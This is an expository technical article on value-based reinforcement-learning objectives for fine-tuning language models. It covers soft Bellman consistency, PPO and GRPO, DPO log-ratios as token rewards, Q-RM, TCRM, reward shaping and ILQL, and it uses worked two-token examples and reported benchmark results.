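# Value-based objectives for fine-tuning language models from token-level rewards

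## Generating text as a decision problem

Value-based objectives are training losses for language models that use an estimate of future reward. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Fine-tuning trains a model further after it has learned from a large body of text. The simplest way to fine-tune is to collect good responses and train the model to copy them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training raises the probability of text that scored well. With a value-based objective, the model or a network attached to it also learns to predict, after each token, how much reward is still to come, and an equation relates that prediction to the token probabilities.

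Researchers have long studied how to predict future reward in reinforcement learning, but have somewhat neglected the idea in language modelling. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted the literature by the classical categories of reinforcement learning and found few value-based methods and many that learn no values.

### States, actions and rewards

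Reinforcement learning describes a task as a sequence of decisions. At each step, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. In text generation, the state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action a is the next token. The language model is the policy π(a|s), the rule that gives each action a probability. An episode is one response, from its first token to the end-of-sequence token or the length limit.

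The set of actions is large, since Yang and colleagues put typical vocabularies at 32,000 to 150,000 tokens. But one pass through the network produces a raw score, or logit, for every token, so a sum or a maximum over all actions takes almost no extra computation, which is unusual for a decision problem with so many actions.

State transitions are more predictable in text generation than in most decision problems. The next state s' is the old state with the chosen token appended, so all the randomness comes from the policy, except when someone or something else adds text. In a conversation, as Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, the state after the last token of the model's turn also includes the user's new message, which the model doesn't control. The output of a tool, such as a search engine, enters the state in the same way.

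The reward r(s,a) is a number for one token in its context. In most set-ups it is zero for every token except the last, whose reward is a score for the whole response, though other sources can supply a reward for each token. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the response. Classical reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, with a discount factor γ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Nearly all training code for language models sets γ to 1, according to Yang and colleagues. This avoids shrinking late rewards in long responses. With γ = 0.99 and a single reward at the end of a thousand tokens, the return at the first token would be about 0.00004 of that reward. The equations below omit γ.

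### Copying example responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs no rewards. It takes a dataset of prompts with example responses and minimises

L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(aₜ|sₜ),

averaged over the dataset, where aₜ is the token that the example has at position t. Statisticians would call this maximum likelihood, and roboticists behaviour cloning.

We can compare SFT with the methods that follow by looking at their gradients, the directions in which training moves the model's parameters. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, wrote the gradients of several training methods in a common form: an average over tokens of some weight times the gradient of log π(a|s). For SFT, the weight is 1 on every token of every example. If an example solution contains a mistake that its writer later corrects, SFT raises the probabilities of the mistake and the correction with equal weight. Reinforcement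 learning methods differ from SFT, and from each other, mainly in where the text comes from and what weight they give each token.

### Values and temporal-difference learning

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward when the policy generates the remaining tokens. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after choosing token a in state s and letting the policy continue from there. Their difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage, which measures how much better token a is than the policy's average choice in that state.

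Suppose a response has exactly two tokens, each either a or b. Only "ab" receives a reward, which is 1, given at the second token. A policy that picks each token with probability 0.5 generates "ab" a quarter of the time, so V(prompt) = 0.25. The value is 0.5 after a first a, and 0 after a first b because the response can no longer be "ab". The advantage of choosing a first is therefore 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and the advantage of then choosing b is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

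Two identities, the Bellman equations, connect these quantities from one step to the next:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The value of a finished response is zero because no reward can follow it. For the best possible policy, a maximum replaces the average in the second line, so V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a). In the two-token problem, the optimal value is 1 both at the prompt and after "a", because the best policy always writes "ab".

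With two tokens one can work backwards from the end and be done. Real text has far too many states for that, so training has to estimate values from samples. The direct way is to let the policy finish the response and use the return it got, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as an estimate of very high variance, since it adds up everything that chance did along the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks one step ahead instead. It compares the current estimate with the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state,

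δ = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s),

and moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ, the TD error. If V is exactly right for the current policy and the next state is certain, δ is the advantage of the token taken: 0.25 and then 0.5 for "ab" above.

Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping, and it spreads reward information backwards slowly. Suppose all values start at zero and the response is "ab". The first pass changes only V(after a), because the step from the prompt to that state has no reward and no difference in value. V(prompt) first changes on the second pass. If a response has a thousand tokens and one reward at the end, a table of values updated one step at a time, in reading order, needs a thousand passes before the reward affects V(prompt). Summing several actual rewards before using an estimate reduces the number of passes, and Murphy recommends these n-step returns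 for sparse final rewards.

Q-learning applies the TD idea to the optimal action values. Its update moves Q(s,a) toward

r(s,a) + maxₐ' Q(s',a').

The maximum in the Q-learning target uses the best next token, even if the data contains a different one. The training text can therefore come from an earlier version of the model, a different model, or people. Whatever produced the data is called the behaviour policy. Learning is off-policy when the behaviour policy differs from the current model, and on-policy when every sample comes fresh from the current model. It is offline when the dataset is fixed in advance. Murphy states that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimal Q if the step sizes shrink suitably and every action in every state occurs infinitely often. No text dataset comes close to meeting this last condition.

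A neural network also does not behave like a table. Training a network this way means minimising the squared gap between Q(s,a) and the target above, while treating the target as a constant. But the same network computes the target, so each update to the prediction also shifts the target, and the estimates can diverge. The usual remedy is a target network, a frozen copy of the value network that computes the targets and is updated to the current parameters only at intervals. Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, proved that under mild regularity conditions this guarantees convergence even with off-policy data and nonlinear networks, provided that the refresh interval is well tuned. Whoever runs the training must therefore tune that interval, and must also hold a second copy of the value network, which can take up a lot of memory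 for a language model.

### PPO and GRPO

The two standard methods for reinforcement learning on language models use policy gradients rather than Q-learning. They sample responses from the current model and follow the average of Â times the gradient of log π(a|s), where Â is an estimate of the advantage. The SFT gradient has the same form, but it averages over example text instead of the model's own and weights every token by 1 instead of Â. A negative Â pushes a token's probability down, which SFT never does directly.

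Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a critic, a network that predicts V(s). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trained the critic by squared error and computed the advantage of each step from the TD errors from that step onward, Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with λ between 0 and 1. For "ab" under the half-and-half policy and a perfect critic, the first token gets an advantage of 0.25 + 0.5λ and the second gets 0.5. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, so it weights each token by Â times the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability at sampling time. The weight drops to zero once the ratio is more than a set margin ε from 1 in the direction that Â favours. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO averaged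 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the ratio.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, drops the critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the weight for every token in the response. It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, and it averages over the length of each response, so each token counts for less in a longer response. Suppose a group contains each of the four two-token responses once. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so both tokens of "ab" get a weight of 1.73 and all the other tokens get −0.58. The opening "a" appears twice in the same state, once with each weight. GRPO identifies "a" as the better opening only by averaging over many samples, and it never estimates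 the value after "a".

This method works, though it looks crude. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems of MATH. They object that the critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, and that it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token is rewarded. Yang and colleagues add that sampling many answers to one prompt is easy compared with running a robot many times, so sampling can replace the critic as a way to reduce noise. They report that critic-free methods in the style of GRPO have become the default. Pointing out that GRPO treats all the tokens of a response alike is not enough to justify using a value-based method instead.

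### Soft values and the consistency equation

So far nothing has kept the model near its starting point. A policy that chases the score of a learned reward model can end up with text that exploits the scorer's mistakes, and the standard protection is a penalty for departing from a reference policy π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the starting one. The objective becomes

J(π) = E[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) − β log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ) ) ],

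where E is the average over responses that π writes. The expected sum of the log-ratios is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the KL weight β sets its price. PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward of each token, while GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term. Not everybody keeps it. *AgentMath* (2025) drops it from GRPO to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out as well. Value-based methods for language models mostly need it, since the derivation that follows divides by β.

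Let V(s) now stand for the soft value, the largest expected return obtainable from s when the return includes the penalties. As before, the value at the end of a response is zero and Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). The penalty for choosing a in s is not part of Q(s,a), but it does count in V(s):

V(s) = max over π of Σₐ π(a|s) [ Q(s,a) − β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) ].

To find the maximum, define Z(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) and a candidate policy

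π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s).

Taking logarithms gives Q(s,a) = β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + β log Z(s). Put this into the sum above, and the reference policy cancels. What remains is β log Z(s) minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So the best policy is π* itself, and the value it attains is

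V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β).

This log-sum-exp is a softened maximum. It approaches the largest Q among tokens with nonzero probability under π_ref as β shrinks toward zero, and the average of Q under π_ref as β grows. The optimal policy multiplies each token's probability under the reference policy by exp(Q/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

One more step gives the equation on which most value-based objectives for language models depend. Since β log Z(s) is V(s), the logarithm of the optimal policy satisfies β log(π*/π_ref) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Replace Q(s,a) by r(s,a) + V(s') and rearrange:

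V(s) − V(s') = r(s,a) − β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ).

This is the consistency equation between value and policy. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) proved a version of it for general decision problems, with a bonus for randomness instead of the KL penalty used here. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) wrote it for language models with a reference policy. The equation holds for every token in every state, including tokens the optimal policy would almost never choose.

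Nachum and colleagues also proved the converse, that any policy and value function satisfying the equation for all states and actions are the optimal policy and the optimal soft value. This makes the equation useful for training. The amount by which it fails on a given token, a Bellman residual, can be computed from text of any origin, and reducing it to zero for all states and actions would solve the problem. Path consistency learning, the algorithm in the same paper, minimises the square of this residual. With a finite dataset, however, one can only check that the residual is small on the tokens in the dataset.

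The predictable next state also avoids a bias in the squared residual. When a user or a tool replies, V(s') in the equation has to be an average over possible replies, but a dataset usually holds just one of them. Squaring the residual for that one reply gives a biased estimate of the error, as Nachum and colleagues note, because the average of a square is larger than the square of the average whenever the replies differ in value.

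Papers define Q differently. Rafailov and colleagues include the reference policy in it, so their Q equals Q + β log π_ref in the notation used here. Yuan and colleagues also divide by β, which gives Q/β + log π_ref. This is convenient because the optimal policy is then the softmax of their Q, the same function a language model uses to turn its logits into probabilities. The optimal policy is the same under all three conventions.

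### The two-token example with a KL penalty

In the earlier example, the response has two tokens and only "ab" earns a reward of 1. Suppose the reference policy is uniform, with probability 0.5 for each token, and β = 1. The calculation starts at the end of the response and works backwards.

If the first token is a, the action values for the next token are 0 for a and 1 for b, so V(after a) = log(0.5·e⁰ + 0.5·e¹) = log 1.859 = 0.620. If the first token is b, both action values are 0, so V(after b) = log 1 = 0. There is no reward for the first token, so the action values at the prompt are the values of the next states, 0.620 and 0, and V(prompt) = log(0.5·1.859 + 0.5·1) = log 1.430 = 0.357.

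The optimal policy follows from the same numbers. It opens with a with probability 0.5·1.859/1.430 = 0.650, and after a it picks b with probability 0.5·2.718/1.859 = 0.731. For every token in the problem:

| State | Token | Reward | Q | π* | log(π*/π_ref) | V(s) − V(s') |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | a | 0 | 0.620 | 0.650 | 0.263 | −0.263 |
| prompt | b | 0 | 0 | 0.350 | −0.357 | 0.357 |
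| after a | a | 0 | 0 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0.620 |
| after a | b | 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 0.620 |
| after b | a | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| after b | b | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The consistency equation holds at both tokens of "ab". For the first token, the left side is 0.357 − 0.620 = −0.263, and the right side is 0 − log(0.650/0.5) = −0.263. For the second, the left side is 0.620 − 0 = 0.620, and the right side is 1 − log(0.731/0.5) = 1 − 0.380 = 0.620. The first token, a, has no reward of its own, but its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.650. The rise in soft value from 0.357 to 0.620 accounts for exactly that change, so a reward at the end of a response reaches an earlier token through the soft values.

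Summing the equation over both tokens cancels V(after a) and leaves V(prompt) equal to the total reward minus the log-ratio of the whole response. The optimal policy generates "ab" with probability 0.650 × 0.731 = 0.475, against 0.25 under the reference policy, and 1 − log(0.475/0.25) is 0.357 again. The three responses with zero reward each have probability 0.175, and −log(0.175/0.25) is also 0.357. All four responses must give the same value because they start from the same prompt.

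The optimal policy writes the one rewarded response less than half the time because β = 1 is as large as the only reward available. With β = 0.1, V(prompt) is 0.861 and the policy puts more than 99.9% of the probability on "ab". With β = 10, the policy opens with "a" only 51.3% of the time, and V(prompt) is 0.260, barely above the reference policy's expected reward of 0.25.

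## Where token-level rewards come from

The two-token example specified the reward, but for a real response of several hundred tokens, someone has to choose where the rewards come from. The literature uses "token-level reward" for at least three different quantities.

### Reward, value and advantage

For the response "ab" again, under the policy that picks each token with probability 0.5 and without a KL penalty, the two rewards are 0 and 1, the action values are 0.5 and 1, and the advantages are 0.25 and 0.5. All three pairs rate the second token higher, and any of them could be used to shade the tokens from bad to good, but a training algorithm can't use them interchangeably. The algorithm adds up the rewards from a token onward to get a return. If it receives action values instead, the return at the first token is 1.5, because the final reward counts twice. In a response of a thousand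 tokens, that reward could count a thousand times. An advantage already accounts for future rewards, so a policy-gradient method uses it directly as the token's weight.

The task also defines the reward, whereas values and advantages depend on the policy that generates the rest of the response. As the policy improves, the value after "a" rises from 0.5 towards 1, but the rewards don't change. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on dividing an outcome among the actions that led to it, Zhang (2026) warns against merging such quantities into one number called "credit". Zhang treats critics, step-scoring models and policy ratios as proxies for a token's effect until someone checks them against real continuations.

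### Task rewards and the KL penalty

Few text tasks give rewards before the end. According to Zhang, this is true even for agents that use tools over 10 to 100 or more turns. A designer can still grade the end result in more detail. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to call software tools for users who write in Spanish. Models often chose the right tool but filled in its arguments in English. The paper compares three scores, each a single number for the whole response. With GRPO and a coarse score, 43.3% of calls were fully correct. A score based on how many stages of the call were right raised this to 51.0%, and one that also included an average grade for the arguments raised it to 55.3%.

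Extra rewards for intermediate steps are riskier. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or delayed endings. One can also infer rewards from example responses by assuming that their writers chose well.

In standard training from human preferences, as Rafailov and colleagues formulate it, PPO receives a reward of β log π_ref(a|s) at each token and the reward model's score at the end. A separate entropy bonus supplies −β log π(a|s). The two log terms together already form a dense reward, but it measures only how far the policy departs from the reference model, not the quality of the text. This reward changes the optimum by design, as the two-token example showed.

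### Log-ratios of a preference-trained model

Preference data consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(R(y₁) − R(y₂)), where R is the total reward of a response and σ is the logistic function. Reward models learn R by fitting this probability to the labels.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it token by token from the consistency equation. Summed over a response, that equation gives

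R(y) = V(prompt) + β Σₜ log( π*(aₜ|sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ|sₜ) ).

Both responses start from the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels in the difference between their rewards. The probability of the label then contains only log-ratios, and maximising it over the data trains the policy. Each term of the sum equals r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s), the soft advantage of that token, so labels on whole responses provide credit for individual tokens. In the two-token example, the soft advantage of opening with "a" was 0.263.

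The derivation holds for a policy that fits the preferences exactly over all possible responses, but real data has a limited number of pairs, and each label constrains only a difference between two sums. Rafailov and colleagues illustrated the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The log-ratios changed mostly at the altered words. They describe this evidence as qualitative.

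Later findings are less favourable. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, show a solution to a school arithmetic problem in which DPO log-ratios give large rewards to line breaks but not to the dollar amounts that determine the answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested whether the token-specific part of a training update points in the direction that raises accuracy. When the reward was a log-ratio between the policy and its reference, the cosine between that part of the update and that direction was −0.01, no better than when rewards were shuffled randomly within each response. That policy had not been optimally fitted to preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the derivation, but many training recipes use log-ratios this way.

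Such recipes can still work. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on mathematics and programming. GRPO averaged 33.5%. PRIME, which uses the log-ratio of a reward model that it updates during training, averaged 36.0%, and SPRO, which uses the policy's own log-ratio, averaged 38.4%.

### Q-RM

Chen and colleagues score tokens with a second language model, the Q-function Reward Model (Q-RM), separate from the one that generates text. Q-RM has its own logits Z(s,a), and they call the softmax of these logits a discriminative policy φ. They replace the reference policy with an entropy bonus, which amounts to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy. At the optimum, β log φ(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so Z equals Q/β plus a term that depends only on the state.

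To learn Z from preferences, they average log φ over each response, where DPO sums. They then drop the softmax's normalising sum, on the assumption that the optimal φ is almost deterministic. What remains is the loss

L = − log σ( β [ mean Z over the preferred response − mean Z over the rejected one ] − m ),

with β = 0.2 and a constant m = 2 in place of a term that varies from pair to pair. After these simplifications, any token scores whose average predicts the preference would fit the loss equally well. The reading of Z as an action value therefore depends on the assumptions.

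In PPO, Chen and colleagues compute the advantage as Z minus a critic's prediction of Z, so they never add up rewards over later tokens. They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with 70-billion-parameter reward models. Average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was 52.6% with Q-RM, 48.0% with DPO log-ratios and 46.7% with a score for the whole response. GRPO reached 49.3%. Q-RM also led when the reward model and the policy both had 8 billion parameters.

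The whole-response reward model picked the preferred answer more accurately than Q-RM, yet it trained a worse policy. Accuracy on pairs of complete responses is evidently a poor guide to how useful token scores are. Q-RM's advantage was less clear on general instructions. A policy trained using PPO with an earlier reward model, which also averages token scores but doesn't derive them from Q-values, won 28.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 27.2% with Q-RM.

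### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

An ordinary reward model produces an output at every token, but training uses only the last one, and the others are close to noise. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains every output with a method called Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM). The target for the output after k tokens is the average final score of responses that begin with those k tokens.

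Write Rₖ for the output after token k and R_K for the output at the last token. TCRM adds two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss:

lookahead consistency: Σₖ ( Rₖ − sg[R_K] )²

smoothness: Σₖ ( Rₖ₋₁ − sg[Rₖ] )²

Here sg, for stop-gradient, means that training treats the bracketed number as a constant. Only the earlier output moves towards the later one.

The first penalty has the desired minimiser because of a basic property of squared error. Fix a prefix, let m be the mean final score over its possible continuations, and predict some number f. The expected squared error is

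E[(R_K − f)²] = E[(R_K − m)²] + (m − f)²,

since the cross term 2(m − f)·E[R_K − m] is zero. Only the second part depends on f, and it vanishes at f = m. For the smoothness penalty, work backwards from the end. The best output one token before the end is the mean of the final score. The best output one token earlier is the mean of those means, which is again the mean of the final score, and so on to the start. The stop-gradient matters here. If both outputs could move, the minimiser would be halfway between the previous output and the expected next one.

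These are the two classical ways to learn a value function, from full returns and from TD targets. If TCRM perfectly fit responses from the half-and-half policy, it would output 0.5 after "a", the ordinary value computed earlier. The soft value of 0.620 is for the optimal policy and includes KL penalties. TCRM therefore learns a value for the behaviour policy, and the change in its output at a token estimates that token's advantage.

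Nikulkov trained models on about 72,000 preference pairs and tested whether they could pick the better response from the first half of each response. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly by an ordinary reward model, TCRM and a model that scores by DPO log-ratios.

| Starting model | First half: ordinary | First half: TCRM | First half: log-ratio | Whole: ordinary | Whole: TCRM | Whole: log-ratio |
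|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3 | 57.6 | 75.3 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0 | 74.3 | 77.8 | 90.3 | 90.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 92.6 | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1 | 88.9 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 93.6 | 82.6 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, this middle-token accuracy rises from 60.1% to 88.9%, a gain of 28.8 points. The headline claim is an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but 50% is not that model's baseline. The larger models improve without doing worse on whole responses. At 1.7 billion parameters the gain is small, and log-ratios do much better on half-finished text.

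TCRM can also locate mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, it scored 44.9, compared with 43.2 for the best log-ratio model. A much larger model trained on labels for each step scored 78.3. TCRM needed mathematical training data to reach 44.9, and the version trained on general preferences scored 23.7.

Since TCRM's outputs approximate values, one frozen TCRM can replace both the reward model and the critic in PPO. This cut peak memory per GPU from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27%) and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). Scores from a separate reward model stayed comparable. An AI judge that compared the resulting texts directly found no significant difference, with TCRM winning 33.7% of the time and standard PPO 34.3%. The judge's comparison used a variant with a small trainable addition to the critic,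 which also saved memory but not time.

Nikulkov ran PPO with λ = 1, so the TD errors add up to the final score minus V(s), and the critic serves only as a baseline. An inaccurate baseline makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it, so this experiment does not need very accurate token values. The values are only approximate, since Nikulkov found that the remaining error correlates with the current output, which would not happen if they were true conditional expectations.

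### Splitting a score among tokens

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, but a step can contain hundreds of tokens. Wu and colleagues divide its score by gradient attribution. They define a token's influence as the change in the step's score when a padding token takes its place. Testing every replacement would take one run of the reward model per token, so they approximate all of them from a single forward and backward pass:

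Iᵢ ≈ ∇R(eᵢ) · (eᵢ − e_pad),

where eᵢ is the vector that represents token i inside the reward model, and ∇R(eᵢ) is the gradient of the score with respect to it. If wᵢ is the token's share of the total absolute influence in its step, and R_s is the step's score, the token receives R_s(1 + ηwᵢ), with η = 0.5. Wu and colleagues add this number to the token's GRPO advantage.

For a 7-billion-parameter model on seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy was 48.0% with GRPO alone, 50.6% with the plain step score added, and 53.8% when attribution divided that score among tokens. Dividing the score added 3.2 points, more than the 2.6 points from the step score itself. Absolute influence works surprisingly well, given that it gives extra credit to a token that lowered the score of a good step. A version that kept the sign reached only 52.6%. Accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 53.8% depending on the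 process reward model, a difference of 3.8 points, compared with the whole method's gain of 5.8 points over GRPO alone.

Other methods divide a reward among tokens without changing its total. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) describes RED, which gives each token the difference between a reward model's scores for successive prefixes. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) divides a sentence's reward into token shares that sum to it, but in practice uses the shares to scale advantages, with clipping.

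One can also estimate values by sampling. Singh and colleagues cut each response at five points, had the policy complete it four times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in success rate. This signal passed their gradient test with a cosine of 0.84. With the same number of updates, the method scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO, but the extra continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. It scored 14.3 points lower than GRPO at equal token budgets and 7.8 points lower at equal training time. Wu and colleagues avoid the extra sampling because their reward model already exists, but they compared methods under equal training settings without equalising compute. A learned critic also avoids the sampling, and Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, strengthen their critic by including privileged information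 in its prompt.

The simplest way to single out tokens is to multiply their weights. Chauhan and colleagues tripled the reward on tokens inside tool arguments, where the language errors occur. The share of calls with arguments in the right language rose from 74.0% to 77.7% under GRPO but fell from 71.1% to 50.8% under PPO. Fully correct calls under PPO also fell, from 45.4% to 25.9%. They attribute the drop to PPO normalising over the whole batch, whereas GRPO compares responses to the same prompt.

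The difference between a reward and an advantage suggests another possible cause. Tripling the advantage of every token available at some position moves the probabilities there faster in the same direction. If PPO instead uses the tripled number as a reward, it becomes part of the returns of all earlier tokens, and the critic has to predict how many argument tokens are still to come.

### Potential-based shaping

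A designer may want to reward progress without changing which responses are best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that such a reward must take. Choose any fixed function Φ(s) of the state, called a potential, with Φ = 0 for finished responses, and replace each reward by

r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s') − Φ(s).

The optimal policy stays the same. To prove it, add up the new rewards over a response. The potential of every intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

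Σₜ r'(sₜ,aₜ) = Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) − Φ(prompt).

The return of every response to a given prompt falls by the same amount, so the expected return of every policy does too. Since the KL penalties don't change, the ranking of policies stays the same. Action values and soft values both fall by Φ(s), so advantages don't change.

In the two-token example with β = 1, set Φ(after a) = 0.62, the soft value there, and Φ = 0 everywhere else:

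| State | Token | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | a | 0 | 0.62 |
| prompt | b | 0 | 0 |
| after a | a | 0 | −0.62 |
| after a | b | 1 | 0.38 |
| after b | a or b | 0 | 0 |

"ab" still earns 0.62 + 0.38 = 1, and "aa" earns 0.62 − 0.62 = 0. The soft value after "a" is now log(0.5·e^−0.62 + 0.5·e^0.38) = 0. The optimal policy still chooses "a" first with probability 0.650 and then "b" with probability 0.731, but the reward for the first token now comes immediately. Setting Φ(prompt) to its soft value, 0.357, as well changes the first-token rewards to 0.263 and −0.357. These are the log-ratios from the earlier table, so the log-ratios of an exactly fitted DPO model are the original rewards, shaped by the soft value.

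Suppose instead that the designer gives a reward of 0.62 for opening with "a" and never subtracts it later. The optimal policy then opens with "a" 77.6% of the time and writes the worthless "aa" 20.9% of the time, up from 17.5%. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains the condition at the end of an episode by noting that each step removes the potential added by the one before, but no step follows the last one to remove what it added. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a simulated bicycle that rode in circles around the start because its designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away.

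Shaping can speed up learning, but it supplies only an initial guess at the Q-values. Wiewiora (2003, *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*) proved that a table-based Q-learner trained on shaped rewards makes the same updates as one trained on the original rewards with its initial Q-values raised by the potential Φ(s). A bad potential can therefore slow learning. ReVal, a value-based method with one squared error per response, also uses a shaping term.

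The guarantee has limits in current practice. *Length Value Model* (2026) notes that it assumes a potential that stays fixed while the policy trains. In GRPO, if shaped rewards are added into one total per response, subtracting the group mean removes the shaping entirely. If a designer instead adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each token's advantage, the later loss no longer offsets the earlier token's gain. For example, if Φ(after b) = 5, opening with "b" would always gain 5 and the second token would lose 5 whichever one the policy chose, so the policy would learn to open with "b". The addition is sound if Φ is the current policy's own value function, because the difference is then an advantage. *TACO* (2026), a method for tool use with GRPO, accordingly uses shaping to argue for its design without claiming a full guarantee.

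### Which signals change the optimum

For text without outside replies and with β fixed, the optimal policy's log-ratio for a whole response is the response's total reward minus V(prompt), all divided by β. Two reward functions therefore have the same optimal policy exactly when their totals differ by the same constant for all responses to a prompt. Any such change is also a case of shaping. After the constant is subtracted from the first token's reward, the potential Φ(s) is the accumulated difference between the two reward functions on the way to s. This sum is well defined because the state contains every earlier token, and it is zero at the end of every response.

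| Signal | What the number is | Effect on the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the last token | Reward | Defines it, together with the KL penalty |
| Bonuses for steps or turns | Reward | Change it, unless they add up to the same total for every response |
| Per-token KL penalty | Reward | Changes it on purpose |
| DPO log-ratios | Soft advantage, if the fit is exact | Only move credit if the fit is exact |
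| Q-RM logits, used in advantages | Approximate action value | Can change it where the approximation fails |
| Differences between TCRM outputs or RED's prefix scores, used as rewards | Change in a predicted score | Only move credit |
| TCRM as a critic with λ = 1 | Value | None, since it is only a baseline |
| Sampled changes in success rate | Estimated advantage | Only move credit, apart from sampling error |
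| Gradient attribution by Wu and colleagues | Amount added to the advantage | Can change it, since the step scores bring in a second standard of quality |
| Tripled argument weights | Multiplier | Mainly change learning speed if applied to advantages, but can change the optimum if applied to rewards |

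## Implicit Language Q-Learning

Plain Q-learning, the obvious value-based method for a fixed set of texts with rewards, overestimates token values. The maximum in its target runs over the whole vocabulary, but the data contains only one or a few of those tokens after any given prefix and doesn't constrain the Q-values of the rest. The maximum picks out the largest overestimate, and bootstrapping carries it back to earlier tokens. A model that generated its own text would eventually write the overrated token and get a poor reward, which would correct the estimate, but offline training generates no new text.

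Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) takes an approximate maximum over only the tokens that occur in the data. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues introduced it in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022). The approximate maximum comes from Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a general offline method that Kostrikov, Nair and Levine described in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021).

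### Expectile regression

If V(s) learns from the Q-values of the data's tokens by ordinary squared error, it converges to their average. IQL makes the error lopsided. With u = Q(s,a) − V(s), the loss for V is

L_τ(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| u²,

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. A token better than V(s) gets weight τ, and a token worse than V(s) gets weight 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9, a good token pulls V up nine times as hard as an equally distant bad one pulls it down. The value that minimises this loss is called the τ-expectile. It is the average at τ = 0.5, and it approaches the largest Q in the data as τ approaches 1. Tokens that never occur in the data don't enter the loss at all.

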